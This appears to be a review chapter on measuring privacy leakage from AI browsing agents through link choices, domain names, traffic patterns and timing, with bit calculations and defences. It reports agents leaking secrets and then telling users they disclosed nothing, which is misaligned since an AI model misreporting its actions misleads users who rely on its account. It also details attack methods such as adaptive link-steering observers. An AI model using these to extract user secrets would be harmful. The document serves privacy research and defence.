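The experiments covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers or recover text that a model had supposedly forgotten. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answer, about 100 when they also saw the probabilities of its words, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. When attackers adapted each query to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03, close to the theoretical prediction of −1. With attacks that did not adapt, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

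The formula is wrong as a general lower bound. If one reply fully reveals a yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false, it leaks one bit. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula would require at least ten queries, although one is enough. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a safer version from Fano's inequality. For K equally likely values, it requires at least

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

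queries, provided that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. If an agent leaked 0.01 bits about the user's condition per session, an operator would need at least 170 sessions to identify it 90% of the time.

The leakage figures are also uncertain. Kaneko and Baldwin trained neural networks to estimate three lower bounds on mutual information and used the highest. They call this conservative, but with limited data each estimate can be too high by chance, and choosing the highest makes an overestimate more likely.

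The experiments do not show how quickly a website could identify a browsing agent's secret. The attackers could send up to 2,000 queries and choose each one, but a shop may see a user's agent only once. The experiments also measured the success of an attack rather than a fixed fact about a user. A passive observer could still be a threat despite the flat slopes for non-adaptive attacks, because those attackers ignored the additional information in the replies, whereas a website operator can analyse everything in the log. The safer formula can be applied to browsing, but the leakage per session has to come from experiments with the agent itself.

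## Measuring leakage through page and link choices

Two studies from 2026 measured how much a website's operator can learn from the links an agent follows. In the first, the operator offered ordinary links and read the log afterwards. In the second, the operator chose the links so as to learn as much as possible.

### A test in which no page forces a disclosure

Shahriar and colleagues built 20 scenarios, each about one kind of secret, such as the user's occupation, subscription plan, bank or union. In each session, the agent completed a task on a website that showed it the secret, then a second task on another website. The second site offered one option for each possible value of the secret and at least one general option. Every option led to a page confirming that the task was complete.

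Each scenario had five versions of the first task, making 100 tasks. The team ran every task three times with each possible value of the secret, using six models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-VL 235B, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.6. All six operated the browser through the same software. Of the 9,760 sessions, 7,720 gave the agent a secret and 1,980 were baseline sessions, in which the agent went straight to the second site. In the other 60, the team checked that the models could fill in a form used in one scenario. In every session, the user's instructions included "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

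The overall percentages exclude the scenario with the form because it tested only one value of its secret. In the remaining 7,630 sessions with a secret, agents chose the matching option in 61.1%, the general option in 31.2%, and a wrong option or none in the rest. In baseline sessions, they chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

Two further comparisons show that the secret caused the difference. Agents chose a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched their secret but in only 1.2% when it didn't, which rules out a fixed preference. The order of the options also changed in every session, so an agent that always clicked the same position would have matched its secret only 17.9% of the time.

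As in the shop example, choosing the general option is also evidence about what an agent has read. If half of the agents visiting a site have just read a relevant private record, seeing an agent choose the general option lowers the probability that it has just read one from 50% to about 26%.

Agents that avoided the leak generally did so on purpose. In 840 sessions, an agent wrote the secret in its notes and then chose the general option, and in 839 of these its reasoning cited the user's privacy instruction. In one session, Gemini reasoned that opening the help guide for the user's subscription plan would disclose the plan to the second site, so it opened the general help page instead.

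Other agents made the revealing choice and then denied disclosing anything. Claude opened the guide for the Premium plan and told the user that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open". In about 1,600 of the 4,663 sessions that leaked (34.5%), the agent's final message stated without qualification that it had disclosed no personal details or account information.

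### Which secrets leaked

Leakage varies widely between secrets and between models, which the overall rate does not show. The table gives the leakage score in percentage points (the rate of matching choices minus the baseline) for nine of the scenarios.

| Secret | Possible values | Average of six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription plan | 3 | 95.6 | 88.9 | 100 |
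| Occupation | 3 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Recent life event, such as a bereavement | 4 | 80.6 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Which listed membership record is the user's | 6 | 60.9 | 5.6 | 92.3 |
| Union, party, congregation or legal-aid clinic | 4 | 57.5 | 41.7 | 78.3 |
| High or low bank balance | 2 | 35.4 | 5.0 | 85.0 |
| Account with a stigmatised service, such as betting | 4 | 10.0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Health provider | 4 | 2.8 | 0 | 10.0 |
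| Bank | 6 | 2.6 | −1.7 | 9.4 |

For 14 of the 20 secrets, every model leaked more than chance could explain. Even when a secret's average leakage across agents is low, individual agents may still leak it. For example, Claude and Gemini never revealed the user's account with a stigmatised service, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 46.7 on the same pages.

The secrets that leaked least were mostly the names of companies where the user had an account. Choosing the matching option meant paying through the user's bank or importing records from their clinic, which an agent could easily recognise as telling a website about "my other accounts". Opening a help guide looks less like a disclosure. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because agents readily signed in through the user's identity provider, such as Okta or Google, with an average score of 84.9.

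The score also depended on whether the agent had needed the secret for its first task. Some first tasks required the secret, such as checking what the user's access level allowed them to change. Others only displayed it, such as calculating membership dues from a page headed with the union's name. Across the 13 scenarios that included both kinds of task, the average score was 70.7 when the task required the secret and 32.0 when it did not.

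The agents' notes probably explain much of this gap. Agents wrote down the secret in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it and in 25.5% when it did not. Once they had written it down, they leaked it at similar rates, 81.3% and 84.8%. A test that shows an agent a private page without giving it a reason to use the contents may therefore underestimate leakage.

Two features of the design could have inflated the scores. First, many of the second tasks asked for an option that suited the user. For example, one told the agent to register the user for an event by "whichever route applies to them", which gave it a reason to choose the union's route. But the scenario about stigmatised services used similar wording and averaged only 10.0, while two scenarios without such wording, about account recovery and two-step verification, averaged over 70.

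Second, the general option was sometimes false. In four scenarios, choosing it meant claiming that none of the listed items belonged to the user, or that the user had not read enough articles to have a preference. An agent asked to attach a document to a copyright claim also has a good reason to identify the document. The website counted the general option as completing the task, but a careful agent might not. Without these four scenarios, the average score across all models falls only from 58.1 to about 54.5, so most of the effect remains.

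### The averages in bits

To convert the percentages into bits, we build a channel matrix from them. Suppose the secret has four equally likely values (2 bits) and the agent behaves like the average agent in the study. In each row, the matching option has probability 0.611 and each of the three wrong options has probability 0.012. The remaining 0.353 covers the general option and sessions with no choice, which the calculation treats as a single outcome.

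Each of the four specific options then has an overall probability of (0.611 + 3 × 0.012) / 4, or about 0.162. The remaining outcome is equally likely whatever the secret, so it contributes nothing to the mutual information, which is

0.611 log₂(0.611 / 0.162) + 3 × 0.012 log₂(0.012 / 0.162) ≈ 1.04 bits.

For min-entropy leakage, the operator guesses the value that matches the agent's choice, or guesses blindly if the agent made no specific choice. The chance of being right is 0.611 + 0.353 / 4, or about 70%, up from 25% before the visit. That is a 2.8-fold increase, or 1.48 bits. The agent leaks about three-quarters of the secret by this measure, compared with about half by the first measure.

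These figures are only illustrative, because the averages combine secrets with between two and eight possible values, so no single secret in the study has this matrix. Replacing the 61.1% matching rate with 80.6, the average score for recent life events, raises mutual information to 1.4 bits. Using 2.8, the score for health providers, lowers it to below 0.1 bits.

The calculation also assumes that agents make the same mistakes for every secret. If, for example, they chose the general option more often for a bereavement than for a new baby, that choice would carry information too. An exact figure requires the full channel matrix for each secret.

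### When the observer chooses the links

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a more active observer, who runs a website that the agent reaches by following a reference on another page. After each click, the observer decides which links to offer next. The observer sees only requests to this website and initially knows nothing about the user's question.

The method resembles twenty questions, in that each link the agent chooses narrows down what the user might have asked. In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 in children. The agent chooses a link about biological mechanisms over one about clinical outcomes, and then a link about the immune response over one about how the disease develops. Neither request contains any of the user's words, but together they reveal part of what the user wants to know.

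The team first compared six signals that such an observer could read. In each trial, the website offered four subjects, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, so a perfect reading would reveal 2 bits. The capacities in the table are theoretical maximums per use of a signal. The last two columns are lower bounds on mutual information, calculated by applying the full version of Fano's inequality to the published accuracy.

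| What the observer reads | Theoretical capacity | Trials with a readable signal | Correct readings among those | Bits per readable signal, at least | Bits per trial, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.35 | 1.30 |
| Which of k links the agent follows | log₂ k | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| How many requests arrive, with k possible counts | log₂ k | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
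| The order of m requests | log₂ m! | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| The delay, sorted into b intervals | log₂ b | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| The amount of data fetched, sorted into b ranges | log₂ b | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.45 | 0.19 |

The first signal carries one bit at a time, so the observer needed two rounds to distinguish four subjects. For link choices, the error rate was 6.2% and the entropy of an event with that probability is 0.335 bits, so the bound is

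2 − 0.335 − 0.062 × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.57 bits.

This assumes that the four subjects were equally likely. The bound per trial is that result multiplied by the share of trials with a readable signal, and it assumes that the subjects were still equally likely within those trials. The bound is least certain for the first signal, where the absence of a request is part of the code, so an agent that ignores the page may look the same as one that is sending a signal.

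Link choice was the most accurate signal and the fastest, taking 6.4 seconds per trial compared with 26.5 for timing. The agent doesn't have to do anything unusual, because it follows the link it finds most useful. The other signals depend on the agent cooperating with an artificial arrangement, such as waiting for a particular period before continuing. The 0.37 bits for timing therefore measure how well agents carry out that arrangement over a noisy connection, and an agent's natural pauses could reveal more or less.

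Liang and colleagues do not give the number of trials behind these percentages or any confidence intervals, so small differences between the signals may be due to chance. The gap between link choice and timing is probably too large to be due to chance.

### More links and finer distinctions

Accuracy fell as the website offered more links, from 93.8% with four links to 50% with 16 when the subjects were clearly different, and from 62% to 13% when they overlapped. A correct guess among 16 subjects reveals more than a correct guess among four, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean less leakage. The next table converts these accuracies into leakage using two measures, again assuming equally likely subjects.

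| Links offered | Correct readings | Mutual information, at least | Min-entropy leakage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, clearly different | 93.8% | 1.57 bits | 1.91 bits |
| 16, clearly different | 50% | 1.05 bits | 3.00 bits |
| 4, overlapping | 62% | 0.44 bits | 1.31 bits |
| 16, overlapping | 13% | 0.04 bits | 1.06 bits |

With 16 clearly different subjects on the page, the observer's chance of guessing correctly rises from 6.25% to 50%, an eightfold increase. With four, the increase is less than fourfold. An observer who will act on a single guess therefore gains more information from the larger page, even though the guess is wrong half the time. The bound on mutual information is higher for the smaller page, because it allows for a wrong guess on the larger page leaving the observer with little idea which of the other 15 subjects is correct.

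For detailed secrets, asking in stages worked much better than asking all at once. The team tested subjects at up to four levels of detail, from a broad field to a specific attribute. At the fourth level, an observer who narrowed the subject one level at a time was right in 49% of trials, compared with 14% for one who offered all the detailed options together.

If every stage had been as reliable as the first, accuracy after four stages would have been about 77%, so the finer distinctions were harder to infer. Even so, 49% could represent a large leak. With four links at every stage, there would be 256 possible endpoints, and the observer's chance of identifying the right one would have risen from 1 in 256 to 49%, an increase of about 125-fold, or 7 bits. A test of only the first stage would have measured less than 2 bits.

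### Recovering questions and profiles

The researchers then combined these stages into an automated system called SNOOP, which stores earlier choices, selects the next question and uses a language model to reconstruct what the user asked. They tested it on two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenHands, and two research agents, IterResearch and Open Deep Research, running each agent on three models.

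The agents worked on 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and on 378 conversation turns from iKAT, a research dataset in which each of 26 users has a profile of personal facts. SNOOP obtained a usable series of choices in 94% of the Stack Exchange trials and 83% of the iKAT trials. It used about six pages of links per question.

The team scored each reconstruction by comparing its concepts with up to five main concepts in the original question. The average F1 score was 0.89 for Stack Exchange and 0.79 for iKAT. It was 0.80 for facts in the users' profiles, such as where they lived or what they studied. Four existing defences lowered these scores by at most 0.03.

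The averages leave out trials that produced no usable choices. Counting those trials as zero would reduce the scores for questions to about 0.84 and 0.66. The scoring also gives half credit for near misses, such as "endocrine disease" for type 2 diabetes.

These scores do not convert into bits, but counting the possible clicks gives a rough upper limit. Six pages, each with four links and the option of following none, allow 15,625 sequences of choices, or just under 14 bits. The exact limit depends on how many links SNOOP offered at each stage. Fourteen bits are far too few to specify the wording of a question, but the team aimed only to recover its meaning. The language model fills in the rest based on what people usually ask about a subject.

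The language model may therefore have supplied most of the recovered detail itself. To check, the team replaced each of the agent's choices with a random one and left everything else the same. The test used Codex with GPT-5.5 and counted failed trials as zero. The score fell from 0.81 to 0.10 on Stack Exchange and from 0.80 to 0.09 on iKAT. When the model received only general information about the subject area and none of the choices, it scored 0.13 on Stack Exchange and 0.12 on iKAT. Nearly all of the recovered detail therefore came from the agent's choices.

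Results varied with the agent and the subject. On Stack Exchange, the score was 0.97 for Codex and between 0.85 and 0.87 for the others. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents that summarise pages or delegate research to other agents may hide some of their choices from an observer. Scores for individual profiles ranged from zero to above 0.9. With Open Deep Research, 26% of the conversations revealed nothing because the agent never made a usable series of choices.

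A user would have had little reason to suspect a leak. On 454 Stack Exchange questions with an accepted answer, Codex's answers covered 93% of the accepted answer's concepts in normal runs and 87% when SNOOP was active. Attempts on the same pages to make the agents send private data directly succeeded in 0.38% of trials, so the agents would have scored almost perfectly on a safety test that looked only for explicit exfiltration.

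The two studies measure leakage of different secrets, so their results are not directly comparable. In SNOOP's tests, the secret was mainly the question the agent was researching. An agent cannot look up the immune response without showing some interest in it, so some of this leakage is unavoidable. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, the secrets came from an earlier task on another site, and the user had asked the agent not to disclose them.

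### What test sites leave out

Researchers use artificial websites so they can control the secret, change one thing at a time and read the server's log. But these sites also determine which choices an agent can make. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, each page listed every possible value of the secret in nearly identical wording. Few real pages would separate a user's possible secrets this clearly, so the 61.1% score is not the chance that an ordinary visit leaks something. However, the score counts only one choice on one page, and a real operator can also see how long the agent took, what else it opened and whether it came back.

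The agents in these tests kept their full history when they moved to the second site. Shahriar and colleagues caution that agents whose software summarises or clears that history might behave differently. They also did not measure how long a secret continues to influence an agent's choices.

Real sites are also less orderly than simulated ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces simulated websites for testing agents and notes that they lack features such as personalised recommendations, changing content and links to outside services. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that mock sites offer a narrow range of designs and that saved copies of real sites restrict where an agent can go. Personalisation matters particularly for leakage, because an operator who already suspects something about the user can offer links that test the suspicion.

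The layout of a page can also affect choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had agents choose among eight products in a mock shop and randomly varied the products' positions. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing it by about 3.4. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

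Shahriar and colleagues shuffled the options, which averages out such preferences, but a real website has a fixed layout. A model may leak less than in the test if the site puts the general option where that model tends to click, and more if the site puts it at the bottom of the page.

Liang and colleagues collected about 42,000 pages from the live web, ran their agents on local copies, and added the observer's link to 2,600 pages that agents had visited early in preliminary runs. The 94% success rate on Stack Exchange is therefore the chance of reading an agent's choices when the link is already on a page the agent is likely to visit. The tests did not measure how often an observer could place a link on such pages on the live web.

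A saved copy of a website also cannot show how the live site treats agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) sent two requests to each of 10,000 popular websites, identical except that one claimed to come from an ordinary browser and the other from ChatGPT's page fetcher. The supposed agent received the same page as the browser from 74% of the sites, a different page from 5% and a refusal from 21%. Many of the refusals were probably aimed at impostors, because another company's genuine fetcher, whose identity sites could verify, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an impostor using its name.

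Both responses could change the leak. An agent that one shop refuses may go to another, which changes the sequence of sites a network provider observes. A site that recognises agents can also offer them links that human visitors never see, so someone checking the page in a browser would not know what choices the agent had.

Failures are another omission. *WAREX* (2025) points out that common tests of web agents assume working websites and a stable network. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), later studies on live sites found that agents completed far fewer tasks than earlier results suggested. Failures may change how much an agent reveals, since it may reveal less if it gives up early or more if it retries with different links.

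Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reasoned about whether the people and systems they encountered were simulated. This is a reason to be cautious about results from artificial sites.

Roh and colleagues ran their agents on live websites, but without a baseline. A tester could provide one by giving agents different invented secrets and sending the agents to the same live site. The tester would record the agents' outgoing requests, because the site's log is not available.

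Live pages change between visits, so an agent's choices could differ for reasons unrelated to the secret. Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem, because a simple comparison of two visits by the same browser flagged 7.2% of sites as different. They fetched each page several times as an ordinary browser, measured how much it changed by itself, and counted only larger differences, which cut false alarms to below 1%. A leakage test could likewise account for page changes by saving the page each agent received and comparing choices only between sessions in which the agents had the same links.

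## Measuring leakage through network traffic and timing

A network observer, such as an internet provider or the owner of a wireless network, can watch the traffic to every site an agent visits but cannot see which links the agent follows.

### What encryption leaves visible

Before a browser fetches an encrypted page, it normally looks up the site's domain name and then repeats the name in the message that opens the connection. Both steps expose the name in plain text unless the user has extra protection. An observer can tell a large transfer from a small one because, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak*, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. The observer can also record when each packet (a small unit of network data) passes and in which direction.

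People browse sporadically, but a research agent contacts 70 to 140 domains in a short burst. It visits sites relevant to the question, so the domain names can reveal roughly what the question is about. An agent researching reproductive health, for example, might contact clinics, support forums and medical sites within minutes.

### Recovering a prompt from domain names

Jeong and colleagues tested how much of a user's prompt an observer could reconstruct from such a burst. The observer saw the whole session but could not read or alter any page. The user used neither a VPN nor encrypted domain lookups.

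A real observer would not have other people's prompts to learn from, so the team ran agents on public research questions and recorded the domains that each question produced. They gave GPT-4o five of these questions with their domains as examples, then gave it a new list of domains and asked it to reconstruct the prompt. They reserved 20 prompts from each of the three question sets for testing.

They scored the results with OBELS (Ontology-aware Behavioral Leakage Scores), which breaks each prompt into a goal (such as comparing or planning), a type of source (such as travel or medical information) and a subject (such as Italy or depression). GPT-4 then compares the original with the reconstruction and gives four scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for one question set and one agent, GPT Researcher.

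| What the observer sees | Same goal | Same type of source | Same subject | Similar level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full web addresses | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 | 0.695 |
| All domains | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 |
| All domains and their timing | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.525 | 0.640 |
| 40% of domains | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 | 0.650 |
| 10% of domains | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
| 2% of domains | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 | 0.315 |

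The claim that the attack recovers over 73% of a prompt's functional and domain knowledge comes from the first two scores in the second row. It means the reconstructions were similar to the originals in goal and type of source, not that the observer recovered 73% of the prompts. The specific subject was harder to recover.

Hiding 60% of the domains made almost no difference, because an agent that visits 70 related sites repeats the same clues many times. Timing gave no consistent benefit. On the same questions, AutoGen and Browser-Use produced less revealing traffic, with goal scores of 0.565 and 0.540. With only 20 test prompts, small differences between these scores may be due to chance.

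### Why an OBELS score is not a number of bits

A measurement in bits compares what the observer knows before and after seeing the traffic. OBELS does not account for what the observer knew before. Many research prompts share the goal of learning about something, so a reconstruction could score well on the goal dimension without using the traffic. Jeong and colleagues do not report a score for reconstructions made without the traffic, so a reader cannot subtract the part of the score due to guessing.

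A reconstruction that correctly narrows the user's question to a tenth of the prompts the observer thought possible recovers log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. One that narrows it to a thousandth recovers about 10 bits, but GPT-4 could give both reconstructions the same score.

Asking the observer to match traces to the 20 test prompts would produce a figure in bits, of at most log₂ 20, or 4.3.

### Inferring traits over a week

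The second experiment used invented users with 32 recorded traits each, such as age, religion and employment. For each user, the team chose five traits and had GPT-4o write prompts that reflected them, explicitly or implicitly, for seven sessions representing a week. AutoGen carried out the research, and Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred the traits of 35 test users from the domains visited.

The figure of 19 traits out of 32 is for the most exposed users, and a trait counts if its similarity score exceeds 0.7. Most users had 12 to 14 such traits with seven sessions, and six to ten with three.

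The scores were highest for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88). These numbers also lack a baseline. Most American adults have health insurance and are not veterans, so a guesser who always gave the most common answer could score well without seeing any traffic. The improvement from three sessions to seven is better evidence of leakage, since the most common answers do not change as traffic accumulates. The average score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for occupational traits and from 0.39 to 0.45 for demographic ones.

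### Decoys and fewer visits

Jeong and colleagues tried hiding the real task among decoys. For each real prompt, a language model wrote up to five decoy prompts on related themes, and the agent researched the real prompt and its decoys at once. With five decoys, the goal score fell from 0.770 to 0.565 and the subject score from 0.520 to 0.395.

They report that their defences made the attack 29% less effective on average. That matches the average fall with five decoys across six measures, the four OBELS scores and two other similarity ratings. One of the two similarity ratings fell by 58%, while the OBELS scores fell by only 20% to 27%. The scores are not in bits, so the 29% is not a reduction in bits. Decoys protected some traits better than others. The median score for occupational traits fell by 24%, but the score for behavioural traits did not change.

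With five decoys, the agent must run six research tasks to get one answer, whereas visiting fewer sites takes less work. A language model rated the agent's reports at 8.55 when they drew on all the domains, 8.54 when they drew on 10% and 7.65 when they drew on 2%. At 10%, the observer's goal score was 0.610, close to the result with five decoys. Most of the visits therefore added to the leak without improving the report.

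Both defences leave some domain names visible. A virtual private network or an anonymity network such as Tor hides the names from the local provider, but the sizes and timing of packets may still reveal which sites the agent visits.

### Website fingerprinting in bits

Researchers have studied this problem for years under the name "website fingerprinting". An observer visits a set of websites, records the traffic pattern of each, and compares a user's encrypted traffic with the recordings. Most studies report the observer's accuracy. In *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, Li, Guo and Hopper (2017) measured the leak in bits instead.

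They recorded 211,219 visits to about 2,200 websites through Tor and extracted 3,043 features of the traffic, such as the number of packets sent. For each feature, they estimated how likely each value was for each website, then used these estimates to calculate the mutual information between the feature and the site. If the user is equally likely to visit any of 100 sites, the identity of the site contains 6.64 bits of information. The most revealing feature, a rounded count of outgoing packets, leaked 3.45 bits.

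Of the 183 most informative features, 45% were redundant, so Li and colleagues grouped related features and estimated their leakage jointly.

The choice of estimator also affected the result. A popular alternative put the total leak at around 2 bits, which is too low. Existing attacks identified the site more than 90% of the time, and by Fano's inequality, that accuracy requires a leak of at least 5.5 bits.

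They also showed that low accuracy doesn't prove that little information leaked. With 100 sites, a guesser who is right 5% of the time may have obtained anything from 0.06 to 6.36 bits. The lower figure is Fano's bound. The higher one applies when the errors follow a pattern, so that each guess narrows the possibilities to two sites, the one named and one other. At 95% accuracy, the range is only 0.33 bits wide. A defence can therefore fool one guesser and still leak almost everything. They measured unusually high leakage from WTF-PAD, a defence that adds dummy packets, and other researchers later identified sites despite it with 90% accuracy.

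*Tik-Tok* (2019) applied the same method to packet timing. Half of the individual timing features leaked no more than 0.69 bits and none leaked more than 2.97, but the features in one category together leaked 5.43 bits. Timing was probably less useful to Jeong and colleagues' observer because the domain names already revealed most of what timing could reveal.

### Recognising agents and browsing styles

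When an agent runs on a company's servers, the local network carries only the traffic between the user and that company, so an observer sees one domain whatever the agent does. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agent's activities still produce recognisable patterns in this traffic. A web search produces one burst while the agent retrieves pages and another while it summarises them. Image generation produces some text, a wait and then a large transfer.

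Their system, AgentPrint, divides the traffic into short slices of time, counts the packets and bytes in each, and trains a neural network on the counts. It identified which of 50 specialised agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 and an accuracy of 86.7%. It distinguished five kinds of behaviour with an F1 score of 0.924. The prompts may have made the task easier, because the team designed them to trigger each agent's main function. An agent for writing emails would be harder to recognise if a user asked it a casual health question.

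The choice of agents can reveal a person's occupation, since programmers and doctors use different ones. Zhang and colleagues grouped occupations into 12 categories and let the observer guess three. The guesses included the right category 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and 58.9% of the time across all occupations. For 49 real people, based on which agents they preferred, the figure was 69.1%, though it could be off by about 13 percentage points because the sample was so small.

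If the 12 categories were equally likely, three blind guesses would succeed 25% of the time, and a 73.9% success rate would mean a leak of about 1.6 bits. The true leak is probably smaller because the team simulated the same number of users for each occupation. Categories with more occupations therefore had more users, and an observer could beat 25% by always naming the three largest.

Song, Wang and Martin (2026), in *PersonaFingerprint*, examined how someone browses rather than which service they use. They wrote 15 profiles, such as a price-sensitive shopper and an impatient skimmer, and had a language model browse ten popular websites in the style of each. A sixteenth class combined several other styles. The observer saw only the sizes, directions and spacing of 1,000 consecutive packets. A classifier trained on traffic from all ten sites chose the right class about 84% of the time, although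 the figure was about 80% in another comparison in the study.

The team used agents as stand-ins for people, but the experiment also measures how much an agent's traffic reveals about its instructions. Real people with the same habits would probably vary more than one model following a prompt.

The next table converts these accuracies into lower bounds on leakage, using the full version of Fano's inequality for mutual information and assuming equally likely classes.

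| What the observer infers | Accuracy | Size of the secret | Mutual information, at least | Min-entropy leakage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 50 agents | 86.7% | 5.64 bits | 4.33 bits | 5.44 bits |
| Which of 16 browsing styles, with 5,000 training samples for each | 84% | 4 bits | 2.74 bits | 3.75 bits |
| Which of 16 browsing styles, with 500 training samples for each | 55% | 4 bits | 1.25 bits | 3.14 bits |

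The last two rows describe the same traffic, so the agents leaked the same amount in both, but an observer with ten times as much training data could extract more of it. Because agents can easily generate labelled traffic, a test with a small training set may greatly understate what a determined observer would learn.

An observer can also be confidently wrong. When traffic came from a style outside the 15 profiles, the classifier assigned it to one of them 34.4% of the time. An insurer or employer who relied on the result would act on a false profile, and no measure of leakage includes that harm.

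### The reply as the source

Even a chat model that uses no tools can leak information through its traffic. Most services stream a reply as the model writes it, often one token at a time. Because encryption preserves length, packet sizes reflect token lengths, and the time between packets reflects how long the model took to produce the tokens.

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether network traffic and timing reveal the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the ones about money laundering. They kept 20 versions of the question out of the training data so that the classifiers could not succeed by memorising them.

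The measure used to score the classifiers combines precision and recall, as F1 does. A random guesser would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models.

Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone. For Claude 3 Haiku, which sent several tokens at once, the same classifier scored 80% from either alone and 91% from both.

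Real observers would be looking for rare conversations. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that if only one conversation in 10,001 concerned the subject, an observer of 17 models could find 5% to 20% of them without a false alarm. They urge caution, and the sample is too small to establish the estimate. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.026%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, there would be about 2.6 false alarms for every conversation on the subject, and an observer who found 20% of those conversations would be right about only 7% of the ones they flagged.

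A yes-or-no fact that is true of one conversation in 10,001 has an entropy of 0.0015 bits, so even a perfect detector would obtain only that much per conversation on average. But the leak would be 13.3 bits for a person whose conversation it detected.

The team tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Adding random padding to each message reduced the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025. All the published scores predate these changes, so they do not measure what those services leak now.

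### Requests the agent never uses

Some agent systems save time by predicting which requests an agent will need and sending them before the agent decides what to do. If the agent turns out not to need a request, the system discards the reply. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) call these unneeded requests *Ghost Tool Calls*. In their example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The system searches for tenancy law, available apartments and personal loan rates, but the agent uses only the results on tenancy law. The companies that received the other searches now have evidence that the user may be short of money, although the user never mentioned it.

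To measure the effect, the team wrote 30 tasks on different sensitive topics and fixed the requests the agent would end up using. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify the topic from what the companies receiving the requests would see. It was right 44% of the time without advance requests and 97% of the time with them. If the 30 topics are equally likely, min-entropy leakage rises from 3.7 bits to 4.9, which is almost the entire secret.

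Removing sensitive text from the records after sending the requests made no difference, because the companies already had the requests. Allowing only read-only requests made no difference either, because a read-only search still reveals its wording. Rewriting the requests in general terms before sending them reduced the success rate to 53%, and answering them from a local source reduced it to 42%. A leakage meter therefore has to count a request when the system sends it, whether or not the agent uses the reply.

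An observer who saw only the destinations, timing and sizes of the requests was right 4% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. But the domain names in the test did not reveal the topics. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that a network observer would learn much more from a system that contacted a specialist clinic or an immigration lawyer in advance.

### How many bits a delay can carry

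None of these experiments limits what a better observer could learn from timing, but the counting bound does. If the observer can sort a delay into b distinguishable intervals, the delay has b possible outcomes and can leak at most log₂ b bits. A sequence of n delays has bⁿ possible outcomes, so the limit is

n log₂ b.

The value of b is the longest possible delay divided by the smallest difference the observer can detect. If an agent waits up to 60 seconds before each request and the observer can detect differences of 0.1 seconds, b is 600. Each delay can leak up to 9.2 bits, and 20 delays can leak up to 185 bits. Liang and colleagues' agents conveyed at least 0.32 bits per trial through timing.

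A developer can lower the limit by making b smaller. If the system rounds every delay up to a multiple of 10 seconds, only six values remain, and 20 delays can leak at most 52 bits. The rounding adds about 100 seconds to the session if the original delays are evenly spread. Making every delay 60 seconds long would reduce the limit to zero, but the session would take 20 minutes.

Random delays are less dependable, because an observer who sees many sessions with the same secret can average them out.

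### Releasing requests on a schedule

Another approach is to send requests at fixed times. For example, the system could send one every 10 seconds, using a dummy request if the agent has nothing ready. The timing is then the same whatever information the agent has, as long as the observer cannot tell dummy requests from real ones. Both kinds need the same size and visible destination, such as a relay that forwards all of the agent's traffic.

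The length of a session can still leak information. A session of up to an hour can contain from 1 to 360 requests, so its length can carry up to 8.5 bits. The system could add dummy requests until the total reached a power of two. Only ten lengths would then be possible, which lowers the limit to 3.3 bits, and no session would more than double in length. Li and colleagues describe a similar defence for Tor called Tamaraw, which sends packets at fixed rates and pads their number to a multiple of a chosen value.

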